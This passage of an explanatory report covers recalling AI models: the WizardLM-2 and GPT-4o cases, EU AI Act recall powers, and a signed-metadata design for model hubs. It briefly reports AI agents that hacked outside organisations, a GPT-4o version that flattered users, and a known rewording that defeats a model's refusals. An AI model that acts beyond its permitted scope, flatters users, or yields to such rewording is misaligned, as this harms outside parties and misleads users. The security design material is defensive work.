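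Users still had the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which also carried risks. When OpenAI released it on 3 September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and said that OpenAI had strengthened its protections as a result.

The later names could easily cause confusion. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presented safety tests of GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model, so a warning about "GPT-6.1" would be ambiguous. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* then announced the next Astra model, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) used the same numbering on 17 November. Because developers cancel releases, a jump from version 6 to version 6.2 is not good evidence that an attacker has hidden version 6.1, though someone who sees the gap might suspect it.

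### Speed, reach, notice and verification

| | WizardLM-2 | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the weights | Anyone who downloaded them | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time to act | Hours | Three days to begin, about four to finish | Before release |
| Reach over existing copies | Only the team's own pages | Every copy serving ChatGPT users | No copies outside OpenAI reported |
| Notice | An apology on X with the reason | Two public posts, the later one detailed | Statements to the press |
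| Could an outsider verify the version? | Yes, with a trusted digest | No | Nothing to verify |

Microsoft's team withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster than OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, but less completely. The team could delete its own pages within hours, but it had no access to the copies others had made. OpenAI left its faulty version in service for three days but could still replace it for every user.

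A downloaded model is easier to verify than a hosted one. Anyone with a trustworthy record of WizardLM-2's digests can still check a copy, even though Microsoft has deleted the original. ChatGPT users had to trust OpenAI's statement that the earlier GPT-4o was back. A server could give outsiders better evidence by having a security chip sign a statement containing the digest of the model it had loaded. Users would also need the approved version's digest from a recent source, and some reason to believe that the same server produced their answers.

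Microsoft couldn't switch off WizardLM-2 on OctoAI's service, and OctoAI's customers couldn't inspect the model files. When another company hosts an open model, the developer has to persuade the host to stop serving it, and the host's customers have to trust that it did.

### Whether open weights can be recalled

404 Media concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". The files are easy to copy, and every copy works without the developer's help. People can keep copies offline or upload them under new names, and the developer has no list of everyone who has one. Even if GitHub and Hugging Face removed every copy they found, somebody could upload another the next day.

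A publisher can put an earlier version of an open model back on Hugging Face's `main` branch, although this won't reach everyone who has the bad version. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator named Roetzer as saying of the GPT-4o reversal, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." This is too strong if it means that the publisher can do nothing.

The main reply to this pessimism is that many users would stop using a bad version if they knew about it. A hospital or a software company doesn't want to run a model that leaks private data, so a reliable notice with a clear reason would be enough. OctoAI's response is mixed evidence for this. The company learned of the withdrawal quickly and looked into the problem, but it kept the model available.

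How much a notice helps depends on the kind of harm. Let *N* be the number of copies in use, *r* the share of their users whom a notice reaches, and *c* the share of those users who then stop. The number of copies still in use is

*N*(1 − *rc*).

Suppose 10,000 people run a flawed model, a notice reaches 40% of them, and three quarters of those stop using it. Then 3,000 people stop and 7,000 continue. If the flaw harms the model's users, for example by flattering them into bad decisions, the notice prevents roughly 30% of the future harm, assuming everyone uses the model equally. The notice is therefore worth sending even though most copies remain in use.

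Withdrawal works much less well against people who want the flaw. A criminal who needs a model that gives dangerous instructions will ignore the notice and can use any of the 7,000 remaining copies. Developers who fear this kind of misuse therefore have to test a model before they publish its weights.

Nobody can guarantee that every copy of a widely downloaded model will be recalled, but a recall notice can still protect users who want to follow it. The case for sending notices is strongest for accidents, such as a faulty configuration file or memorised personal data, and weakest for deliberate misuse.

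### How many users stop

The size of the benefit depends on *r* and *c*, and nobody seems to have measured either for a withdrawn model. The reports on WizardLM-2 say that several people re-uploaded it, but not how many people deleted their copies or kept using them. Download counts, such as those for the malicious models on Hugging Face, don't show how many people later deleted the files.

The nearest figure comes from GPT-4o's retirement. According to Analytics Insight, OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day and most usage had moved to GPT-5.2.

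This measures interest in a superseded model, not compliance with a safety withdrawal. OpenAI also counted users before it removed the model, when they could still choose it freely. Even 0.1% of a service's users would be 100,000 people if it had 100 million daily users. Some users had formed strong emotional attachments to GPT-4o, so they would probably have been the least willing to give it up after a notice.

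The figure is also a poor guide to downloaded models because people had to choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT to keep using it, whereas a downloaded model keeps running until somebody replaces it. Users who don't hear of a withdrawal, or don't act on it, stay on the old version. Many Windows PCs remained vulnerable to BlackX for a similar reason.

A hub could measure part of a notice's effect by comparing requests for the withdrawn version before and after the notice. This would miss everyone who loads the model from a local cache, including many people the notice never reached. Companies could measure the effect better by recording which model digests run on their servers and when each one disappears.

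## The EU AI Act: legal powers to withdraw and recall models

Microsoft's researchers and OpenAI withdrew their models by choice, but the EU AI Act can legally require withdrawal or recall. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who put AI on the EU market, according to the copy of its original text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is something people can use directly, such as a face-recognition program. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many systems. A large language model on Hugging Face would usually be a general-purpose model, and a chatbot that a company builds with it would be a system.

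### Withdrawal and recall in the Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall in terms of AI systems. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

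Because a measure only has to aim at these results, it can count as a recall even if most copies remain in use. In the earlier example, a notice persuaded 3,000 of a flawed model's 10,000 users to stop using it. A similar notice about a system could count as a recall, even though 7,000 people would still be using the system. A hobbyist who runs a system at home isn't a deployer, so the definition doesn't cover that copy.

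The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions in place, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows. The Act doesn't define the recall of a model. The same idea can be applied to models fairly easily, but many recipients of a model are companies that build it into their own systems, not deployers. It is unclear whether a model recall would have to reach those companies' customers too.

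### Duties for high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as identifying people from their faces (Annex III of the Act), or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers, usually the developers, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall such a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaks the Act's rules. They must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, importers and authorised representative. If the system presents a risk, they must investigate the causes and report the fault and the corrective action to the authorities.

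Releasing a newer version does not trigger these duties, so a provider can leave the older system in use if it still complies. A recall may also be unrelated to how a system behaves. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, a national authority can recall a high-risk system if the provider persistently fails to register it or supply its technical documentation. A recall notice should therefore include the reason, because deployers may need to respond differently to missing paperwork than to a dangerous fault.

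The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), blaming late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties above now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 20*.

Systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit in time can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Because a major redesign would end the exemption, providers have a reason to keep supplying an old version instead of replacing it. A small safety fix would probably not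 count as a significant change, but a provider who is unsure may decide not to make it.

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before it withdraws or recalls a system from that country's market. It can enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

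### The Commission's power over models

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request these measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the provider's ordinary duties under the Act;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
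- restriction of the model's supply, withdrawal or recall.

A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The article requires an evaluation before risk-reduction measures but not before a recall. However, a passage from the Act's introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing providers' obligations. A developer who had met every obligation could therefore argue that the Commission had no grounds for a recall, and the Commission could reply that the article itself contains no such limit.

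The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A ban could stop new downloads from the developer, but it would not disable copies people already have.

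### No known recall so far

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). Those models include many of the old ones an attacker might replay.

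The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

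By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market.

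### Carrying out a recall of downloaded weights

If the Commission asked the developer in the earlier example to recall version 3, which people downloaded in May, the Act's recall provisions would cover only part of what the recall would require.

| Task | Specified in the Act | Left to technical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | The system or model concerned | Digests, and how to find derived models |
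| Reach the people who run it | For high-risk systems, whom to inform | The channel, and how to reach anonymous or offline users |
| Prove the notice genuine | Publication of the AI Office's decisions on systems | Signatures and protection against replay |
| Record compliance | For systems under the AI Office, a description of the measures taken | Evidence that copies are out of use |

Article 93 refers only to "the model". A name would not be precise enough, because people may have renamed their copies or be running version 2. The developer could identify version 3 by the digest of its manifest. A list of individual file digests needs more care, because versions 2 and 3 might share a tokenizer, and blocking that file would disable both. During an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the weights, so its experts could compute the digests. In September, the Commission declined to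 comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

The developer may have no way to contact people who downloaded version 3 without an account. A notice to the air-gapped machines that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe would have to wait for the next manual delivery.

Recipients also need to know that a recall notice is genuine, because an attacker could send a false one to shut down a competitor's service or push users back to a weaker version. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions on the systems it supervises, so recipients can check a notice against those decisions. The Act's recall provisions don't require a signed notice that software could check automatically.

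The Parliament and Council's file of the Omnibus, dated 8 July, has a digital seal that guarantees its integrity and authenticity. But that file has blanks where the later version on EUR-Lex gives the date 27 July 2026. A reader with only the sealed file would have an authentic text but not the final one. A recall notice could go out of date in the same way.

A company that logs the digests of its running models can show when it removed version 3. The AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data needed to check compliance. If such an order covered the weights, a company might have to take them out of service but keep a locked copy as evidence. For general-purpose models, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested prove ineffective. The Act doesn't set a percentage of copies that must be out of use before a recall counts as effective.

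### Open releases and other people's copies

Releasing a model free of charge doesn't by itself exempt its developer from the Act. The Act's definition of a provider includes people who charge nothing, but a model counts as made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services would probably meet that condition, but a student who uploads a copy of somebody else's model probably wouldn't.

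Article 93 applies only to providers. For a model like WizardLM-2, the Commission could therefore send its request to Microsoft, but not to the people who uploaded new copies. A host such as OctoAI, which offered the model without developing it, might not count as its provider either. A model hub that supplies only weights could argue that it isn't a distributor, because the Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available.

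Companies that build high-risk systems have a better chance of hearing about a fault. Under the amended Article 25, they must have a written agreement with the suppliers of their models and other components, covering the information and help they need. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement could require the model's developer to report withdrawals and list the affected digests. An agreement may be hard to arrange for open weights, which anyone can download without contacting the developer.

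In the Omnibus, lawmakers acknowledged that developers have less control over an open release. When explaining a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, they called for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, including as open source. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that it should not have to retrieve every copy of a recalled model, although the passage doesn't govern recalls.

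### Updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices. The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system can fall under both this law and the AI Act, so a manufacturer can't avoid the duty to fix security flaws just because its product contains a model.

As adopted, the law requires manufacturers to address vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must deliver security updates securely and without delay, and tell users what action to take. Most of these duties were due to apply from 11 December 2027. If a smart camera contains an open model with a security flaw, the camera's manufacturer must address the flaw even if the model's developer has stopped maintaining it. The manufacturer must also report the flaw to whoever maintains the model.

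These duties concern weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they would cover a hidden backdoor in a model but probably not a tendency to flatter users. It is unclear whether weights published on their own count as software, which the law defines in terms of computer code. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

The law leaves the update method to the manufacturer. A camera maker could use The Update Framework or a simpler scheme with sequence numbers, but it would have to decide for itself how a camera should detect that somebody is withholding an update.

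## How The Update Framework could be applied to a model hub

A model hub could handle part of that problem for a camera maker by publishing signed, numbered and expiring metadata about its models, as The Update Framework (TUF) requires. The camera's software could then detect both a replayed old model and a withheld update. No large hub appears to do this. The design below is an illustration that draws partly on existing projects, but no hub or standards body has adopted it.

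*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) makes the nearest proposal, for registries of AI software packages. It points out that TUF assumes a single trusted repository, and suggests using TUF inside each registry together with a signed chain that records a package's route between registries. This would also suit models, which often travel from a developer to a public hub and then to a company's own registry. Even with this chain, the company's registry would have to pass on the hub's latest metadata for its users to learn that a model had been withdrawn.

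### Who signs what

In TUF, a target is a file that the framework helps clients obtain. On a model hub, each target would be the signed manifest of one model version. The manifest already lists the digests of the weights and other files, so a 400 GB model needs only one short entry, and users can download the weights from any mirror.

| Part of TUF | Equivalent on a model hub |
|---|---|
| Target | The signed manifest of one model version |
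| Delegated targets role | A publisher, for models under its own account name |
| Bins | The hub, for publishers without keys |
| Snapshot and timestamp roles | The hub's servers |
| Root and top-level targets roles | The hub's administrators, with offline keys |

Each publisher's metadata would also list a small file named `current`, containing the digest of the manifest that the publisher recommends. A client would make TUF's usual checks on the timestamp and snapshot metadata, check the publisher's metadata, then fetch the manifest and compare its digests with those of the model's files.

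In The Update Framework, a client that finds a "terminating" delegation for a publisher's models ignores any metadata about them from later roles. A thief with the hub's online keys therefore couldn't add a false version of one of those models. The delegation would also have hindered the name reuse that Unit 42 demonstrated, because a stranger who registers a deleted account's name doesn't have the old publisher's key.

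The hub couldn't simply delete a departed publisher's metadata file, because TUF clients report a failure if a file they have seen listed disappears from the snapshot. The hub's administrators would have to take over the delegation and sign an empty list, which is a valid way under the specification to indicate that no files are available.

Judging by Docker's experience, most account holders probably wouldn't manage their own keys. The hub would sign for them automatically with online keys, using hashed bins like those in PyPI's plan. As in that plan, an attacker who broke into the hub could get malicious files signed. This falls short of one of TUF's stated goals, that online keys should not be used to sign for files people install.

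### A precedent for Git repositories

Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, and The Archive Framework already applies TUF to Git. It treats each commit as a target, and its examples are repositories of laws. Its documentation, *Updater Implementation*, describes a separate repository that holds the TUF metadata and one small file for each protected repository. Each file contains the identifier of that repository's approved commit. The publisher signs the targets metadata with a hardware key, and an automated build service signs the snapshot and timestamp.

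The client copies the metadata repository to a temporary location and checks its commits one at a time, from the last one it had to the newest. If a check fails, it stops. Otherwise it updates the protected repositories, but only as far as the approved commits.

A model hub could borrow the small file that holds an approved identifier, which is much like `current`. Two other choices would suit a hub less well. The publisher has to sign new metadata after every commit to a protected repository, and a model's developer wouldn't want to fetch a hardware key to correct a README. Git's commit identifiers also depend on SHA-1, a digest function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same digest. In this design, developers would sign only releases, and the manifests can use a stronger digest function.

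According to The Archive Framework's documentation, nothing stops a user from running the ordinary `git pull` command and fetching unapproved files. Hugging Face's users could bypass TUF just as easily if the hub offered it only in a separate program. The checks would have to be part of `huggingface_hub`, the client that most programs already use.

### Releasing, repairing and withdrawing a model

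In the earlier example, a developer released three versions of a model, withdrew the third and went back to the second. Under this design, the developer would sign new metadata each time:

| Month | Developer's action | Metadata version | `current` points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Releases version 1 | 1 | Version 1 |
| March | Releases version 2 to repair the refusals | 2 | Version 2 |
| May | Releases version 3 | 3 | Version 3 |
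| June | Withdraws version 3 and reinstates version 2 | 4 | Version 2 |

In June the developer changes only the metadata, so version 2 keeps its files, manifest and signature from March. Under Secure Boot's minimum generation numbers, by contrast, the developer would have to sign version 2 again with a higher number.

Suppose an attacker replays metadata version 3 in July to make people install model version 3. A client that has seen metadata version 4 rejects the replay, even though model version 3 is higher than the version it has. The same client would have accepted the developer's instruction in June to go from model version 3 back to version 2. The attacker can still deceive a new client, or one that last connected in May, until the last timestamp file from before the withdrawal expires.

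An offline key is inconvenient in an emergency because the person who holds it may be away when the developer discovers the missed safety test. TUF lets a delegated role delegate part of its authority, so the developer could give its incident team a separate key that is valid only for withdrawal notices. A thief with that key could cause disruption by publishing a false withdrawal, but couldn't release a malicious model.

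### The size of the metadata

Malspark counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. Assume that each entry in the metadata takes 100 bytes, roughly enough for a short name, a version number and a digest. One list of all the repositories would then take

3,273,389 × 100 bytes ≈ 327 MB.

Models on the hub change constantly, so clients would have to download a new list at almost every check. If a million clients checked once a day, the hub would send 327 terabytes a day.

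As at PyPI, a separate metadata file for every repository would only move the problem to the snapshot. With 16,384 bins, the snapshot takes

16,384 × 100 bytes ≈ 1.6 MB.

Each bin covers about 200 repositories and takes about 20 kB, so a client that uses one model downloads less than 1.7 MB of metadata. If every repository listed ten versions, each bin would grow to 200 kB, still far smaller than the model. Each publisher with its own key adds 100 bytes to the snapshot, or half a megabyte for 5,000 publishers. The hub could therefore give a few thousand major publishers their own roles, but doing so for every account would make the snapshot too large.

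PyPI's number of bins isn't the best one for every user of a model hub. If *n* is the number of repositories, *b* the number of bins and *k* the number of models a client uses, each in a different bin, the client downloads about

100*b* + 100*kn*/*b* bytes.

The download is smallest when *b* = √(*kn*). For a client with one model, about 1,800 bins would be best, and the download would shrink to 0.36 MB. Using 16,384 bins suits a client with about 80 models. A hub could reasonably choose either number, since even a small language model of 3.5 GB is about 2,000 times as large as the bigger download.

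These figures leave out the list of publishers' keys, which new clients would need in full. Returning clients would need it again only when a publisher joined or changed a key.

### How long a withdrawal can stay hidden

TUF's expiry dates limit how long an attacker can use old metadata to deceive a client that checks for updates. A model server may run for months between checks, so its operator also has to include the time until the next check when estimating how long the server could run an outdated model.

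As before, let *V* be the period for which each timestamp file is valid and *d* the amount by which the server's clock runs slow. Let *C* be the interval between the server's checks. By the earlier calculation, an attacker who controls the connection can make the server accept old metadata for up to *V* + *d* after the hub publishes a withdrawal. If the server checks just before that limit, the old metadata passes and the server doesn't check again for *C*.

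The withdrawal can therefore stay hidden for at most

*V* + *C* + *d*.

If nobody interferes, the server detects the withdrawal at its next check, within *C*. The table assumes an accurate clock. A clock five minutes slow would add five minutes to the last column.

| Metadata valid for | Server checks every | Longest delay, no attack | Longest delay, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
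| 1 day | 30 days | 30 days | 31 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 1 day | 31 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |

A server that answers 100,000 requests a day could answer 200,000 requests with a withdrawn model under the daily settings and six million under the monthly ones. The middle rows show that shortening only one of the two periods doesn't help much against an attacker.

Operators can remove *C* from the sum by having the server raise an alarm as soon as its stored metadata expires, rather than at the next check. The limit then falls to *V* + *d*, which in the last row is 30 days instead of 60.

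Many programs check a model only when they load it. For example, in the workflow that ralphbean proposed for OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the production server verifies the model's signatures and attestations before serving it. For such a program, *C* is the time between restarts, so a server that runs for six months could miss a withdrawal for six months even without an attack. It would need a separate process to check for withdrawals while the model runs.

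When the time limit passes, the server can detect that its information is out of date, but not whether the attacker was hiding a withdrawal, a routine release or nothing at all.

### Deleting an entry is a poor recall notice

The developer could withdraw version 3 by removing its manifest from the metadata. But a client that requested the manifest couldn't tell whether it had been withdrawn or its name was misspelt, as with a deleted repository on Hugging Face.

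A server already running version 3 has no reason to request that version's manifest again. It would request `current`, which would show that version 2 is now recommended, but not whether version 3 is dangerous or just no longer preferred. People with renamed copies would have even more trouble, because TUF identifies targets by path and they may not know the original path.

Removing the entry is still useful, because it stops software that can't read notices from installing version 3. People who already have the model also need an explanation.

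### A signed status statement

The explanation could be a short signed file about one exact version. For version 3, it might contain:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Digest of version 3's manifest | Identifies the version under any name |
| Status | Withdrawn | Lets software choose a response |
| Reason | The developer missed a required safety test | Helps people judge the urgency |
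| Replacement | Digest of version 2's manifest | Shows what to install instead |
| Issue date | 12 June | Shows which of two statements is newer |
| Expiry | 19 June | Makes software look for a newer statement |

Four statuses would cover the example. "Current" and "superseded" versions are both usable. Users shouldn't install a "withdrawn" version, and they should stop using a "recalled" one. The developer might recall version 1 in March, because anyone can look up the rewording that defeats its refusals. If version 3 later passed the missed test, the developer could sign a new statement for the same digest, and nobody would have to download the files again.

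Software should treat an expired "current" statement as no information, because the developer may have changed its mind. But it should keep applying an expired "withdrawn" or "recalled" statement until a newer one replaces it. Otherwise an attacker could cancel a withdrawal by blocking its renewal for a week.

The hub would list these statements as TUF targets, so clients could detect old ones. Each statement also has its own signature, so people could send it by email or on a memory stick. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) describes a similar format for withdrawing permissions from AI agents, with statements that recipients can verify offline. *Evidence Revocation and Status Protocol for Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) lets authors mark signed evidence as superseded or revoked. Neither draft covers models, but a format for models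 could borrow from both.

Sometimes a warning about a model needs to be signed by someone other than its publisher. Mir2k, who uploaded two of the malicious models found in November 2026, would never have signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating every attestation as a claim by an identified party, and lets hubs make their own claims. A hub could therefore sign a statement that it had disabled Mir2k's models for containing malware. Each organisation would decide whose statements to act on.

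### A warning that anyone can delete

Status statements seem to fit naturally in the single attestation file that OpenSSF plans for the second version of OMS. The developers first proposed a format in which each line of the file is a separate signed attestation.

Suppose the file for version 3 has three lines: the model's signature from May, a clean security scan from May, and the withdrawal from June. Anyone who stores or forwards the file can delete the last line. The other two still verify, so version 3 looks like a signed model that passed its scan. Maruseac named deleted lines as a problem with the proposal and said some tools would also be unable to interpret some of the attestations.

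The *Bundle layer specification*, which defines a file of this kind for in-toto attestations, warns that the file as a whole is unauthenticated. An attacker might therefore delete valid attestations, replay obsolete ones or add irrelevant ones without anyone noticing.

The model's own signature wouldn't reveal the deletion under a change that ralphbean (2025) proposed, which excludes attestation files from it by default.

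Some early code would also have made the order of the lines matter. Ralph Bean's *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations* added each new signature at the end of the file but read back only the last line. The in-toto specification forbids results that depend on the order. With this code, anyone who deleted the last line would also choose which attestation the software read next. Bean closed the proposal in April 2026 and said its contents would move to another one, so the format was still unsettled.

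in-toto recommends what it calls monotonic policies, under which deleting an attestation can never turn a refusal into an acceptance. A rule against models with a withdrawal notice fails this test, while the safer policy mentioned earlier, which requires a recent statement of support, passes it.

TUF could protect the file as well. If the hub listed the file's digest as a target, removing a line would change the digest and the client would detect the mismatch. An attacker could still send last month's complete file with its matching metadata, but only until that metadata expired.

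### Finding the affected deployments

A company that receives the statement about version 3 still has to find out where it uses the model. GUAC, the dependency-mapping tool that Maruseac hopes to use for AI, can already do this for ordinary software.

In GUAC's *Reacting to a supply chain incident*, the user marks one version of a Debian time-zone package as bad, gives a reason, and asks which other software depends on it. The results include container images for Kubernetes, Redis, Nginx and Python. The user then marks a whole source repository as compromised and finds 13 packages connected to it. GUAC's *Query for a patch plan via CLI Demo* shows a query that lists what to repair, starting with the faulty package, and whom to contact, if the database includes that information.

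A company could load its models' manifests and deployment records into GUAC in the same way. A small program could then read each new status statement and mark the digest in it as bad.

Suppose the company fine-tuned version 3 to make a customer-service assistant. It then quantized the assistant, storing the weights less precisely to save space, and installed the result on 500 laptops. The original model, the assistant and the quantized copy have different digests, and the developer's statement contains only the original's. If the company signed a record of each step, GUAC can follow the links from version 3 to the laptops. If an employee quantized the assistant without recording it, GUAC can trace version 3 only as far as the assistant, and the laptops keep the withdrawn model.

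The Coalition for Secure AI says producers must sign every derived model, and the planned OMS file could include an attestation that one model is a quantized copy of another. The company would make these records itself, so it wouldn't need the developer's help. On a public hub, anyone can upload a converted copy without saying where it came from.

Researchers can sometimes infer a model's origin when it isn't recorded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and a proposed searchable atlas of public models that could help detect derived ones. Watermarks hidden in the weights are another option, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that current watermarks for tracing content to a model can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or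 pruning, and warns that anyone relying on such methods must allow for false results. A false match could shut down a harmless model, so these methods are better for choosing which models to inspect than for disabling them automatically.

People also need to know why a model was withdrawn before they decide what to do about models derived from it. If the original memorised private data, a quantized copy probably still contains that data, but a mistake in the original's configuration file may not affect the copy.

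### A draft for the whole life of a model

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) went further than OMS in linking such records. It was an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

Sharif describes a chain of signed attestations in which each contains the digest of the one before. The chain runs from the training data through the weights, any quantization and the deployment on a server. At the end, the server signs every answer it gives. The quantization record includes the digests of the original and quantized weights, the tool that made the conversion, and the size of the error in each layer, since an unusually large error could be a sign of tampering.

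In 2024, such a chain could have let OctoAI's customers recognise WizardLM-2 behind the name `mixtral-8x22b-finetuned`, because every signed answer would have contained the digest of the model that produced it.

The draft protects the freshness of answers but not of models. It recommends accepting an answer only if its timestamp is within 300 seconds, and rejecting any that repeats a one-time number. Its revocation procedure covers stolen keys that servers use to sign answers. To withdraw version 3, a hosting company would have to revoke a key that nobody had stolen, and doing so would not affect people running their own copies.

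Sharif includes an optional step in which the customer compares the model's digest with a list of known good versions, but does not describe where the list comes from or how to keep it current. Status statements, delivered with TUF's expiring metadata, could supply the list.

### Outages and offline machines

Sigstore's blog post on TUF calls regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part". If the hub's signing service fails, the metadata expires, and every client that requires fresh metadata stops at about the same time. Docker's expired certificates had a similar effect on a small scale in 2025. An attacker could also shut down a company's model just by blocking the company's connection to the hub.

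Re-signing the metadata well before it expires helps by giving engineers time to repair the signing service if it fails. If the hub signs every day and each timestamp file is valid for seven days, they have at least six days. An attacker could then keep a server that checks daily from learning of a withdrawal for up to eight days, compared with two if each file were valid for one day. That delay seems acceptable for most models, though perhaps not for one that controls dangerous equipment.

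Operators can also respond differently to expired metadata and to a recall. When metadata expires, a hospital's server could refuse to install new models but keep the existing one running and alert the staff. It would stop that model only after receiving a genuine recall. An attacker who blocks the connection could then keep a recalled model in use, but the staff would have been warned that the metadata had expired.

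Offline machines, like the one that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested, need metadata that stays valid for longer than the gap between deliveries. If the metadata is valid for 100 days and the machine raises an alarm at expiry, an attacker could hide a model's withdrawal for at most 100 days, plus any clock error.

### Old versions for research

Scientists need old models to repeat experiments that used them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication, and in 2.9%, the provider had already retired the model. A third of the 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement.

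Most of these models ran only on their developers' servers. Open-weight models made up 12.2% of the mentions, and they appeal to scientists partly because a researcher can keep a copy. If every client refused superseded versions, open models would lose that advantage.

Freshness doesn't require users to run the latest version. A researcher can have current information showing that version 1 is superseded and still choose to run it. The software could ask the researcher to identify version 1 by its digest, then record that the choice was deliberate. Papers would also be easier to reproduce if they gave the digest and the model's status on the day of the experiment.

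A recall is a harder case. If version 1 had memorised patients' names, the patients' interest in having copies destroyed would conflict with other scientists' interest in checking published results. An archive open only to approved researchers might be a compromise for some models, but for others the experiment may become impossible to repeat.

### The power to disable a model

If popular software applied signed recalls automatically, whoever controlled the signing keys could disable a model on thousands of computers. A hub might be tempted to do this to a competitor's model, and a government might order the hub to disable a model for political reasons. Even a justified legal recall could disable the model for users in countries where the law doesn't apply.

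Separate signers reduce this danger. The hub can sign its own claim that a model is unsafe, but it can't sign in the publisher's name. Organisations can choose to stop a model only when the publisher recalls it, or only when both the publisher and an independent body do. A recall statement has to include a reason, which outsiders can examine. The design doesn't delete files, so an operator who thinks a recall is wrong can override it.

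These safeguards are weaker than they look because most people never change the default settings. The monotonic policy also lets the hub disable a model without signing anything. If software accepts only models with a recent statement of support, the hub can disable one by withholding the next statement. A publisher that goes out of business would also disable its own models, because it would stop issuing statements.

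Users could get the statement directly from the publisher, which would help against a hostile hub but not if the publisher no longer existed. Refusing to run a model whenever its statement has expired would also let anyone who can block new statements disable the model. The safer default is therefore to warn when a statement expires, and to refuse only for organisations that ask for it. The drawback is that an attacker who withholds a recall triggers only a warning, which a busy operator may dismiss.

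### Users who ignore the notice

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a company hosting a closed model can deliver a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt one. The Update Framework (TUF) wouldn't change this, because people can bypass its checks on computers they own.

Better metadata would mainly increase how many people hear about a recall. In the earlier example, a notice reached 40% of a flawed model's 10,000 users, and 3,000 stopped using it. If automatic checks doubled the reach to 80% and the same share of notified users responded, 6,000 would stop. People could respond less if warnings appear too often, so software should interrupt them for recalls but not for every new release.

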